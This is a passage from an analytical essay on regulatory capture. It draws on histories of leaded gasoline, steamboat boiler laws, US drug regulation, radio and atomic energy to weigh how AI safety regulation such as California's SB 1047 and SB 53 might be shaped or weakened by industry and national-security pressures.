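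At the conference, Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an apparent "gift of God" and argued that the country should not give it up over unproven fears. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had warned that the poisoning would build up so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded fuel before the government noticed. The Surgeon General appointed a committee, which examined 252 men in Ohio, many of them drivers and garage workers, over several months. In January 1926 the committee reported no good grounds for a ban, but it said that longer exposure might lead to a different conclusion and urged the government to keep studying the question.

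The government did not carry out the studies of leaded gasoline recommended in 1926. For the next four decades, most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, a doctor whose laboratory at the University of Cincinnati depended on money from Ethyl and its partners. Kehoe maintained that some lead in the body was natural and harmless, and that critics should have to prove injury. The Public Health Service relied on a voluntary limit on the lead in each gallon. In 1959 it accepted Ethyl's request for a higher limit, while its advisers regretted that nobody had done the recommended studies.

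This arrangement began to fail in 1965, when the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. The Clean Air Act of 1970 then gave the new Environmental Protection Agency power over fuel additives. The same law required carmakers to cut exhaust fumes, and they chose to use catalytic converters, which lead ruins. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and now wanted unleaded fuel. In 1973 the agency ordered a gradual reduction in the lead added to fuel. Ethyl sued and won before a three-judge panel, but lost by five votes to four when the full court reheard the case in 1976. The agency cut the permitted lead by about 90 percent between 1985 and 1986, and the United States ended sales of leaded fuel for road use at the start of 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

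The average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, so the rule achieved what its opponents had doubted it could. But the outcome gives only limited reason to hope that evidence will eventually lead to regulation, because the response to Patterson's findings might have come much later if the car industry had still profited from lead.

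Social media is closer to AI than either case, since the product is software and some of the companies are the same. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from most liability for what their users post. The big social networks did not exist yet, so they could not have shaped the law, but they later defended it and lobbied against federal bills on privacy and child safety. In July 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3, but that Congress ended without a House vote on it. Enforcement of older laws was also weak. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a grantmaker said that Facebook had enabled racially targeted housing advertisements, and that officials sometimes let companies break long-standing rules for ten years because the officials did not understand what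 was happening. Lobbying explains only part of this record. The constitutional protection of speech also defeated several state laws, and would have done so without any lobbying.

### Studies that look for the pattern in AI

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, most of them American. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which is the danger that Stigler's followers stress. One of the three, an economist, thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model can cost a billion dollars.

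| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews that named it, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money, jobs and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to experts and famous executives | 7 |
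| Media capture | Sponsored content and close ties with journalists | 7 |

Agenda-setting came first partly because it is a broad category, which includes warnings about losing to China as well as the safety policies that companies write for themselves. A former congressional staffer described a subtler version, in which companies prefer to fight over technical details. The staffer compared arguing with them about those details to arguing with the military about its own statistics. On advocacy, Wei and colleagues had public records as well as opinions, and these showed that industry had hired 85 percent of the people who lobbied in Washington on AI in 2023. Two experts independently brought up Cédric O, a former French digital minister who joined the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU AI Act that would have benefited the company.

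The ranking partly reflects the researchers' own list, because the interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels before asking which mattered most. More importantly, most of the experts were describing pressure on a process that had hardly begun, and did not think that industry had captured American AI policy.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how safety technology can help keep regulation weak. It draws on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 described file-sharing programs as code that reduces the burden of the law on the people who use the code. Some techniques help a company avoid an existing rule. In 2018, Google and Mastercard combined encrypted records to find out whether people who saw an advertisement online later bought the product in a shop. Google argued that the encryption prevented either company from seeing anyone's identifiable data. The arrangement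 may have protected customers from snooping, but it also supported an argument that privacy law did not apply.

Companies can also influence rules that do not exist yet. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities and promise to add safeguards if a model crosses some threshold. Yew and Judge noticed that companies called these tests rigorous when defending their own commitments and "nascent" when discussing legislation. OpenAI used "nascent" in 2023, and in 2024 Amodei wrote of SB 1047 that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". If officials accept both descriptions, they will treat the tests as reliable enough for voluntary promises but too immature for a statute.

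That resembles the tobacco industry's call for more research, but the two descriptions do not strictly contradict each other, because a test can be the best available and still be a poor one to fix in law for ten years. Amodei also told Newsom in August 2024 that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, and a tobacco executive of the 1960s is unlikely to have said that about a warning label. Yew and Judge argue that officials should ask what else the techniques do, without claiming that they fail to protect anyone. That question is relevant to SB 53, which goes further than any voluntary tobacco code but still relies on a framework that the developer writes.

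In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to count instances of capture in the news. They drew on earlier research and their own discussions to list 27 mechanisms of capture in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, pressure through the market, evasion of law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They then recorded 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

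The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 they had shared with one another because they concerned capture. For the other 75, they searched Google News for stories published around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025. They got 24,629 results, kept only Reuters stories, filtered those by headline words such as "OpenAI", "Musk" and "antitrust", chose 181 that looked relevant, and sampled from those.

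Two members of the team coded each article separately. They chose identical mechanisms for 21 articles, partly overlapping ones for 44 and entirely different ones for 35. Each pair then discussed its differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. Some disagreement was likely with so many labels available, but the fact that coders shared no labels on a third of the articles suggests that the mechanisms are hard to tell apart.

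Influence over public debate was the most common group. The most frequent arguments were that regulation stifles innovation (16 percent of the articles) and that it is red tape (15 percent). Evasion of law was the second most common group, and mainly involved companies ignoring antitrust, privacy, copyright or labour law or interpreting it in contentious ways. The researchers found no capture in 11 of the Reuters articles.

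### From attempts to outcomes

These studies record what companies tried and which channels they used, but none shows that the pressure changed a rule, which Carpenter's standard of proof requires. Several of the 27 mechanisms would not count as capture even if they succeeded. For example, a company that trains a model on pirated books may have broken copyright law without weakening it. Birhane and colleagues also count a minister who repeats an industry argument, though ministers sometimes do so because they find the argument convincing.

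The choice of articles also affects the totals. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles the researchers collected themselves and 3 percent of the Reuters articles. The revolving door appeared in 24 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second.

The bias does not necessarily exaggerate capture, though. Reporters cover what ministers and executives say at summits about innovation and red tape, but they aren't present when a lobbyist privately suggests a change to a definition. Wei's experts ranked direct advocacy second among the channels, yet it barely appears in the Reuters sample. News coverage probably understates the share of influence that happens in private rather than through public argument.

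The researchers anticipated much of this criticism. Birhane and colleagues call their work descriptive, say that it cannot show whether any mechanism changed a regulatory outcome, and recommend larger samples from more varied news outlets. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the team also says that it cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence, though it thinks one "certainly seems to hint at" the other. That caution fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. Wei and colleagues are more consistent. They warn readers not to conclude that industry has captured American AI policy or will inevitably do so, and say that their findings do not predict what will happen once rules take effect.

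A defender of the forecast can still reply that proof of corrosive capture always comes too late to be useful. Researchers published the first study based on the tobacco industry's internal documents in 1995, more than forty years after the meeting at the Plaza. A legislator in 1965 who insisted on seeing the companies' private views before suspecting their motives would have given them the delay they wanted. This is a good reason to design rules on the assumption that companies will try to weaken them, but it gives little reason to predict that they will succeed, because we would also lack incriminating documents if AI companies meant what they said.

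Tobacco and lead companies kept strong rules away for decades, but nearly all the major companies wanted the same thing during that time. Ethyl lost its most powerful ally when carmakers needed unleaded fuel, and the cigarette makers stopped acting together in 1996, when Liggett, the smallest of the big companies, settled with several states. AI developers already disagree in public about which laws they can accept. If that continues, an industry-wide campaign for weak AI rules will be harder to hold together than the tobacco campaign that began in 1953.

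## The view that capture can be prevented

The United States made its food, roads and bank deposits safer, sometimes against fierce opposition from industry, during the same decades in which airlines and tobacco companies got much of what they wanted. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) collects work by political scientists, lawyers and economists on why some agencies resist industry influence better than others. It concludes that capture is usually partial and that good design can limit it. People who expect effective safety regulation for AI rely on this conclusion.

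### Capture as a matter of degree

Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when an industry makes regulation less useful but the regulation still benefits the public. They call it strong when the public would do better with no regulation or with an entirely new regulator. In the book's conclusion, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, they express the difference as a formula. If B is the benefit of a rule, K its cost and C the loss due to capture, capture is strong when B − K − C falls below some cutoff, which could be zero.

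Suppose the ferry agency's stability test prevents $100 million of harm a year and costs $40 million. The companies then win an exemption for older boats, which reduces the benefit by $25 million. The test still leaves the public $35 million better off, so a legislature that repealed it because of the exemption would make things worse. If the exemption reduced the benefit by $70 million, the test would do $10 million of net harm, and the legislature should repeal or replace it. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most agencies suffer from weak capture, as in the first case, and that strong capture, as in the second, is rare. Their evidence comes mainly from a limited number of American agencies, so it supports the claim that capture is often preventable better than the claim that strong capture is rare.

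They also think scholars have exaggerated capture by accepting poor evidence for it. Scholars often cite an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while doing little of it. The letter shows what one interested lawyer expected, but it doesn't show what the commission did. Stigler also set a low standard of evidence when he wrote that a policy's intended effects "should be deduced from the actual effects". As Roger Noll pointed out, every regulation moves money from some people to others, so a scholar who looks for a winner will always find one.

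### Testing a decision about radio

Carpenter's test is stricter. A critic must first give an account of the public interest that others could show to be mistaken. The critic must then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused much of it. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that statutes could supply the account of the public interest, since elected legislators passed them. This works badly if the industry shaped the statute. A state office that faithfully administered SB 53 would pass such a test however lenient SB 53 is.

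In February 1927 Congress created the Federal Radio Commission to end a scramble among 732 stations for 89 wavelengths. A wider broadcasting band would have made room for more stations, but on 5 April the commission declined to widen it. The usual explanation became that established broadcasters had quietly arranged to keep out competitors.

The 1927 law told the commission to serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", so a critic can judge the commission by that standard. The order, printed in the first annual report of the Federal Radio Commission (1927), cited the inconvenience that a wider band would cause listeners. A critic could fairly reply that listeners would have gained from more stations in the long run. It is harder to show that the commission moved away from the public's interest, because David Moss and Jonathan Decker found in their chapter of the book that listeners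 also supported the decision, as a way to keep costs down and protect the quality of existing broadcasts.

At public hearings the week before, industry representatives joined scientists in what the commission called "united opposition" to widening the band. The broadcasters benefited from the decision, but since every major interest group agreed with them, nobody can show that their arguments determined it. The charge of capture therefore fails. In their summary of the chapter, Moss and Carpenter put the evidence of capture at "essentially zero". That is fair about secret influence, though they say little about the open lobbying.

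The economist Thomas Hazlett made the broader charge that the 1927 law was a bargain in which broadcasters accepted public duties in return for protection from new rivals. In *Radio Regulation Revisited*, Moss and Fein (2003) reply that legislators feared a few owners would control political speech if anyone could own a frequency outright. Moss and Fein don't rule out self-interest, but find little in the legislative record that contradicts the legislators' stated reasons.

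The test is so demanding that it will miss some real capture, as Carpenter and Moss admit. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the American case closest to passing, but even there they find proof that the airlines caused the policy "elusive". We should therefore be less confident about the strongest example of protected incumbents, but also wary of assuming that capture didn't happen because it hasn't been proven.

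### Steamboat boilers

High-pressure steam boilers made American river travel fast and cheap, but they sometimes exploded. On 25 April 1838, all four boilers of the steamboat Moselle blew up near Cincinnati, killing about 150 people. The Senate had already passed a safety bill that year, and the House agreed to one after the explosion.

The 1838 law required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and "The Democracy"*, explains why this achieved so little. Federal judges chose the inspectors, but the judges often lived far from the ports and knew little about the applicants. The inspectors had only their own opinion to go by, and the owner paid five dollars for each certificate. Because boats passed through many districts, a captain could look for the most lenient inspector. This led inspectors to lower their standards because others might.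 The law also exposed negligent crews to manslaughter charges, but in ten years prosecutors brought only 18 cases and won nine. Officials later reduced or cancelled the penalties in six of those nine.

Some of the exact instructions the law did give were mistaken. It required crews to open the safety valves whenever a boat stopped, which may have set off an explosion in some conditions. It also required iron rods or chains in the steering gear, which made boats so hard to handle that Congress dropped the rule in 1843.

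On 28 July 1852, at least 70 people died near New York when the Henry Clay, a boat that had been racing another, was lost. Congress passed a much longer law 33 days later. It could act that quickly partly because a Senate committee had recommended many of the technical provisions twelve years earlier.

The new law changed who the inspectors worked for. The president appointed nine supervising inspectors, each with a territory. Inspectors now drew annual salaries, according to House Divided, a history site at Dickinson College. The supervisors met as a board that could make rules, license engineers and pilots, and decide cases. Every year an inspector had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working level. A weak boiler would leak or split but not explode, because water under pressure stores far less energy than steam. Builders had to use iron plates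 stamped with their grade, and each boat needed a safety valve locked away from the crew.

Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated how many boilers exploded on the western rivers, chiefly the Mississippi and its tributaries, for every mile that a passenger or crew member travelled. Averaging their yearly rates over each period gives these figures:

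| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838, before the first law took hold | 34 | 286 |
| 1839–1852, under the first law | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–1860, under the second law | 2 | 28 |

The death rate in the table fell by about 69 percent after each law, but travel was already getting safer as builders improved their boilers and crews gained experience. After allowing for that trend and for the age and crowding of the boats, Langlois and colleagues found that the 1838 law had no detectable effect, but that the explosion rate after the 1852 law was about 65 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Their projection implies that about 22 boilers would have exploded in 1853 without the law, and five did. By 1860 the gap had narrowed to about ten expected and six actual, so the law partly brought forward improvements that were coming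 anyway. About 1,190 people died in these explosions in the eight years to 1852 and about 580 in the next eight, although traffic was some 70 percent heavier.

Other changes besides the inspections helped make boats safer. Most explosions happened at or near docks, where stopping the engine used to stop the pumps that fed water to the boilers. Around 1850 boats widely adopted a separate pump that kept running. In 1849 the government also printed 10,000 copies of a report on boiler explosions, which spread the results of experiments it had paid for in the 1830s. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research may have done more for safety than the inspections. But their own figures are slight evidence against this, because they found no sudden improvement when they looked for one starting in 1848 or 1850.

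The owners also benefited from the 1852 law. Those in the West had wanted the government to pay for inspections, and owners persuaded Congress to drop a rule that treated any explosion as evidence of negligence. If that was capture, it was weak capture, because passengers still ended up much safer.

The 1852 law left enforcement to local officials, and that enforcement failed in April 1865, when the Sultana, carrying more than 2,400 people and with a badly repaired boiler, exploded near Memphis and killed over 1,700. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the Washington University Law Review, points out that the boat was already breaking the law. In 1871 Congress therefore put the inspectors under a central service with uniform qualifications and the power to limit passenger numbers. The Coast Guard has those duties today.

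### Drugs, 1906 to 1962

American drug law developed in similar steps. In 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described the filth of Chicago's meatpacking plants, and within months Congress passed laws on meat inspection and on food and drugs. The drug law let the government act against adulterated or falsely labelled medicines, but it did not require sellers to test a medicine before selling it. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the law covered false claims about a medicine's contents but not about what it could cure.

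In 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, dissolved the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and sold the mixture without testing its safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration could seize the product only because its name, Elixir Sulfanilamide, falsely implied that it contained alcohol. A stronger drug bill had been before Congress since 1933. It passed in June 1938 with a new requirement that companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the agency raised no objection within 60 days, sales could normally begin.

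That power kept thalidomide off the American market. The sedative caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies, most of them in Europe. From September 1960, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the agency, held up the American application by repeatedly asking for better evidence. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent more than two years investigating the drug industry, and the industry's allies had weakened his bill. After the Washington Post told Kelsey's story in July 1962, Congress strengthened the bill and passed it that October. Companies now had to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and wait for the agency's explicit approval.

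The 1962 law was only loosely related to the disaster that produced it. Its main addition concerned drugs' effectiveness, but Kelsey had stopped thalidomide with the safety power that Congress granted in 1938. The reformers used public alarm about thalidomide to solve a different problem that they had been studying for years.

### Conditions for reform

A visible disaster gave legislators a reason to act quickly in 1838, 1852, 1938 and 1962, and each time someone had already drafted much of the law. The harm was also easy to measure, because a doctor could connect a death with a boiler explosion or a medicine within days. Organized groups wanted stricter rules. Steamboat engineers in Cincinnati petitioned Congress in 1844 for compulsory training and licences, and women's organizations campaigned for the drug bill in the 1930s. By then the Food and Drug Administration had a scientific reputation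 to defend, and it toured an exhibition of dangerous products that it could not act against under the 1906 law.

Leaded petrol also began with a shocking disaster, the deaths at the New Jersey plant in 1924, but no federal agency had power over petrol, and the harm to the public built up too slowly for anyone to see. Tobacco killed far more people than boilers did, but one at a time and decades after their first cigarette. A disaster therefore seems to help most when the harm is quick and traceable. There are too few cases to say which of the other conditions are essential.

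### Safeguards and the evidence for them

An agency founded in a crisis will still be dealing with the industry ten years later, after public anger has faded. Moss and Carpenter review several ways of keeping such an agency independent.

Publicity has some of the best evidence behind it. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste over the chemical industry's vehement objections, after the press exposed the contamination of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State. A study of the early twentieth century found that legislators were more likely to break with their usual voting patterns on an issue after an investigative article about it. Mine inspectors have also enforced the rules more aggressively after highly publicized accidents. However, publicity does little about harms that reporters can't see.

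In-house expertise also seems to help agencies resist capture. The legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared three public-health agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration, with the federal firearms bureau. The health agencies had their own scientists and a wide range of allies, and were more independent of the industries they regulated. The comparison covers only four agencies, and gun politics could account for some of the difference.

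Public comment on draft rules lets other groups see and answer what companies tell the regulator. The political scientist Susan Webb Yackee found that state and local officials did this at the Department of Transportation. Some governments also pay advocates to represent consumers. These advocates do best when they share a clear purpose and know the subject as well as the companies do.

Splitting authority between agencies is a more doubtful remedy. In one economic model it makes collusion harder, because a company has to win over several regulators. But the political scientist Nolan McCarty's work suggests that in very technical fields, each agency might end up with too few experts and depend even more on the industry.

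Courts can strike down a rule that lacks evidence, and judges with lifetime tenure have little to gain from pleasing an industry. But courts act only after someone sues, and companies can sue too, as Ethyl did over lead. The White House office that reviews the costs and benefits of major rules deals with so many industries that no single one can easily dominate it. Its defenders want it to also examine failures to regulate, which would make it more useful against corrosive capture.

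A legislature can also avoid giving an agency a dual mandate, a duty to both promote and police an industry. Many people blamed capture for the failures of the Minerals Management Service before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. The political scientist Christopher Carrigan found that voters and legislators had also pushed the agency towards the industry by giving it aims that were hard to reconcile. Congress had separated the promotion of nuclear energy from its safety regulation in the 1970s for similar reasons.

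### Old laws and SB 1047

*Boiler Wrecks* uses this history to criticize California's vetoed SB 1047. The bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. By one projection, falling computing prices would cut the cost of a run that size from $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, so models as large as the ones that worried legislators would no longer have been covered. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but not the dollar figure. The note compares this flaw with that of the 1906 drug law, which covered a medicine's ingredients but not whether it worked.

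Less convincingly, the note also compares SB 1047 with the 1838 steamboat law, because the bill left technical details to a state agency and a new board. The 1838 law left the details to scattered inspectors with no agency behind them, and Congress solved that in 1852 by giving power to a board of salaried officials. SB 1047 was closer to the 1852 law. Congress needed five years to correct its mistake about steering chains, and only a body that can amend its own rules is likely to produce the precise, easily updated rules that the note recommends.

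The note recommends two existing models for keeping such a body independent. Nuclear inspectors have offices inside the plants but report to regional officials elsewhere, and the drug agency consults outside scientists under strict conflict-of-interest rules.

The state laws passed since 2025 have dropped the training-cost threshold, though they still rely on computing power. New York's law is the most promising judged by the steamboat record, because all the large developers pay for an office that can write rules. The Illinois audits are more like the 1838 inspections. Their safeguards against conflicts of interest are an improvement, but a developer can still look for a lenient auditor.

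### Deaths and delays

Critics can object that in nearly every case protection arrived after people had died. Thalidomide is a partial exception, since the worst harm occurred abroad and an existing law limited it at home. But Kelsey had that law only because of the deaths in 1937. This is a serious problem for anyone who fears that the first major AI disaster could be too large to learn from. Supporters can reply that legislators should draft strong bills now and require developers to report smaller incidents, so that a minor accident is enough to get the bills passed. That would bring protection sooner, but only if a minor accident comes before a major one.

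Laws written in alarm can also be bad. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required a person carrying a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle, and it limited speeds to four miles an hour, or two in towns. Legislators were thinking of steam engines weighing up to fourteen tons, and railway and carriage companies lobbied for strict limits because they feared the competition. The rules later applied to light motor cars too, until Parliament relaxed them in 1896. *Boiler Wrecks* reports the common view that they delayed Britain's car industry by three decades and lost the country its early lead. Three decades must be too high, since practical petrol cars appeared only in the mid-1880s, but even ten years is a long delay for a new industry.

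Drug approval raises the same objection with more at stake, because patients can die while they wait. Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law. Some of the missing drugs would have been ineffective, as were about a third of the more than 3,000 products approved between 1938 and 1962 that the government later reviewed. Others would have helped people. A regulator has reason to be too slow, because the public blames it for approving a bad drug but rarely hears about a good one it delayed.

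In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration to demand faster access to experimental treatments, and in 1992 the agency adopted a faster approval route for drugs that treat serious diseases. So a strict regulator can move faster when the people who lose from its delays organize against them. With AI, the people who lose most directly from delays would include the developers, who are far better organized than the patients were.

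## The view that national security will override ordinary regulation

Some people expect AI regulators to compete with military leaders for control of the technology, which the civilian agencies that inspected boilers and approved medicines rarely had to do. On this view, once a technology determines which country is stronger in war, security officials make the main rules for it, and the civilian rules that companies lobby over matter little.

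Suppose a ferry company's engineers build an engine that also makes submarines nearly silent. The ferry agency can keep checking life rafts, but the navy will now want to decide who may buy the engine, which foreigners may see the drawings, and perhaps whether the company may sell it to the public. The company could become a contractor that builds what the navy orders. The navy could also protect the company from rivals and lawsuits because it needs the engine.

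### The forecast for AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this forecast in June 2024, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought plans for licences and safety standards missed the point because the United States would not leave superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) to a start-up, just as it would not have let Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after a frightening demonstration of AI or the discovery of Chinese spies in the leading laboratories. He expected the companies to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national project by 2027 or 2028, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site.

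Aschenbrenner expects national security to override ordinary regulation partly because a private company probably can't protect its models from theft by a determined foreign intelligence service without its own government's help. He also thinks that no chief executive should have sole command of something comparable to a nuclear arsenal, that competition may push companies to skip precautions, and that ordinary regulation would be too slow in a year when the situation changed every week. He does not predict formal nationalization. The companies might work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and once the danger had passed they could sell civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its experience with bombers to build airliners.

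He cites the spring of 2020 to show how suddenly a government can change course. Congress went from near indifference about Covid to spending more than a tenth of national income within weeks. This is good evidence that governments can act quickly, but poor evidence that they will take control of a technology, since the government paid drug companies billions for vaccines and left the vaccines in private hands. The atomic bomb is a better precedent because the state kept the technology for itself, although it started slowly. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about such a weapon in 1939, officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for research, and the full effort began in December 1941.

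In August 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, predicted a milder "soft nationalization", in which the government would gradually gain influence over the companies without changing who owns them. That December, Marc Andreessen said that officials in the Biden administration had told him they wanted a few large companies to run AI under close government control. Andreessen was explaining why he had turned against that administration, so his account needs some caution. If it is accurate, the government could impose security control and protect the incumbents at the same time.

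*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a report on how to make a single government-run project less dangerous, acknowledges that experts disagree about how likely such a project is. The first of the dates Aschenbrenner predicted are only now arriving. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blogger's check of his predictions, finds that commercial deals and looser export controls have departed from the security response he expected, though the US and China have both tightened some controls.

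### Atomic energy, from monopoly to private reactors

In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission and made it the owner of all material that could fuel a bomb and the plants that produced it. The same law barred Americans from exchanging information with other countries, even about industrial uses of atomic energy (Vermeer, 2024, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*). The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, though some American policymakers had believed that their country's monopoly would last indefinitely.

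Companies did most of the nuclear work under state ownership. In 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission employed about 6,700 people and its contractors about 135,000, according to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992). General Electric ran the Hanford works in Washington State and DuPont ran Savannah River in South Carolina, both of which made material for bombs. But the companies did this work for one customer, and none of them could own a reactor. Aschenbrenner's forecast describes these years well.

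The government then gave up its monopoly, also for reasons of national security. Britain was making progress with power reactors, and officials feared that if the Soviet Union won what one commissioner called a "nuclear power race", countries short of energy would turn to Moscow. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed companies to own and run reactors under licence. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, think that international prestige mattered more to Congress than any need for electricity. The act left the commission responsible for making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards.

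Companies were slow to accept the offer, because nuclear plants would cost much more than coal plants and nobody expected quick profits. The commission therefore offered them research in its own laboratories, subsidies, and a seven-year waiver of charges for using government fuel. Many Democrats on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the commission for Congress, still thought progress was too slow. In 1956 Congress narrowly rejected a bill that would have ordered the commission to build six plants itself. So the early pressure for results came from politicians at least as much as from the industry.

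### How promotion weakened safety work

In January 1956 a group of power companies led by Detroit Edison applied to the Atomic Energy Commission to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to make more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The commission's outside safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. In June the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he would attend the ground-breaking on 8 August, although the commission had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The commission refused to show Michigan's governor the advisers' report, and on 2 August it granted a "conditional" permit by three votes to one.

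Commissioner Harold Vance, who voted for the permit, admitted that the commission would not ordinarily grant one before it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme. The company could answer the open questions during construction and would need a second licence to operate. This was reasonable up to a point, since nobody could learn much about large reactors without building some. But the company would have spent millions before the commission ruled on the plant's safety, which made it much harder to refuse the second licence. In October 1966 part of the reactor's fuel melted after a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant, though nobody was hurt.

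Private insurers would cover accident damage only up to $60 million per reactor, and General Electric threatened to stop work on a plant in Illinois unless the government provided more. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and limited total liability for an accident to the combined $560 million. Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million figure, "rather arbitrarily" in Walker and Wellock's words, to avoid an open-ended commitment to the industry. In the same year, a study for the commission put the property damage from the worst accident at up to $7 billion, so the cap would have covered 8 percent of it. Victims would have had to appeal to Congress for losses above the cap.

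A liability cap also reduces what precautions are worth to a company. Suppose a $10 million safety system reduces the chance of a $7 billion accident by one in 500 over a plant's life. On average it saves $14 million, so the public would want it. With liability capped at $560 million, it saves the company and its insurers, including the government, an average of only $1.1 million. The company has no financial reason to install the system unless a regulator requires it, so the cap made it more important to have a regulator willing to do so. In return, Anderson's act added two safety measures, making the advisers' reports public and requiring a hearing on every reactor application. The commission accepted both to get the insurance.

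The cap was due to expire in 1967. In 1964 the commission asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to update the 1957 accident study, hoping for lower damage estimates. But reactors had grown, and the new estimates were higher. The scientists calculated that the worst accident could contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania and cost $17 billion, and one early estimate put the deaths at 45,000. A second contractor tried to work out how likely such an accident was. Reactors had run for a combined 1,500 years without a catastrophe. That record showed with 95 percent confidence only that the yearly risk for each reactor was below one in 500, because even at that risk, 1,500 years without a catastrophe would happen by luck about one time in 20.

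A frightening figure would help the opponents of new plants, but a reassuring one would suggest that the industry no longer needed the cap. Commissioner John Palfrey noticed that the commission appeared to be treating the risk as small enough for city-dwellers to bear but too large for the manufacturers. He wanted to publish, but the commission showed the drafts to an industry committee, whose chairman opposed releasing them in detail, and persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to mention them. In June 1965 the commission conceded in a two-page letter to the Joint Committee that damages could be "substantially more" than the 1957 estimate, but gave no numbers. Palfrey went along with this, and told an activist who asked for the new report that none existed. Congress extended the cap for ten years.

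Orders for reactors then surged. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent while its caseload grew by about 600 percent, which left each employee with more than four times as much work. The new reactors were much larger, and by 1967 experts had concluded that a melting core might break through the building meant to contain it, so safety depended on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested at full scale.

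The commission's reactor development division, which existed to advance the technology, controlled the money for those tests. Its director, Milton Shaw, put a growing share into the breeder, which both the commission and the Joint Committee treated as their top civilian priority. Annual spending on safety research for ordinary reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. The regulatory staff could ask for more but not order it. White House budget officials asked why the commission needed safety research at all if it was already licensing reactors as safe. Walker also blames poor management by Phillips Petroleum, the contractor for the main test reactor, and the budget cuts of the Vietnam War, so the dual mandate does not explain every delay.

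In late 1970 researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a real reactor. About 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The model was too crude to prove that real systems would fail, but nobody had predicted the result. The commission kept the tests from the public, and at first from the Joint Committee, until the Washington Post reported them in May 1971. The commission issued interim cooling rules the next month without waiting for its own task force to finish studying the problem, partly to avoid delaying licences.

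Walker and Wellock worked for the agency that inherited the commission's regulatory duties, which makes their criticism of the commission more persuasive. They also credit the commission with often making pessimistic assumptions when it reviewed plants. In 1971 it proposed cutting permitted radioactive releases by a factor of about 100, over the industry's protests.

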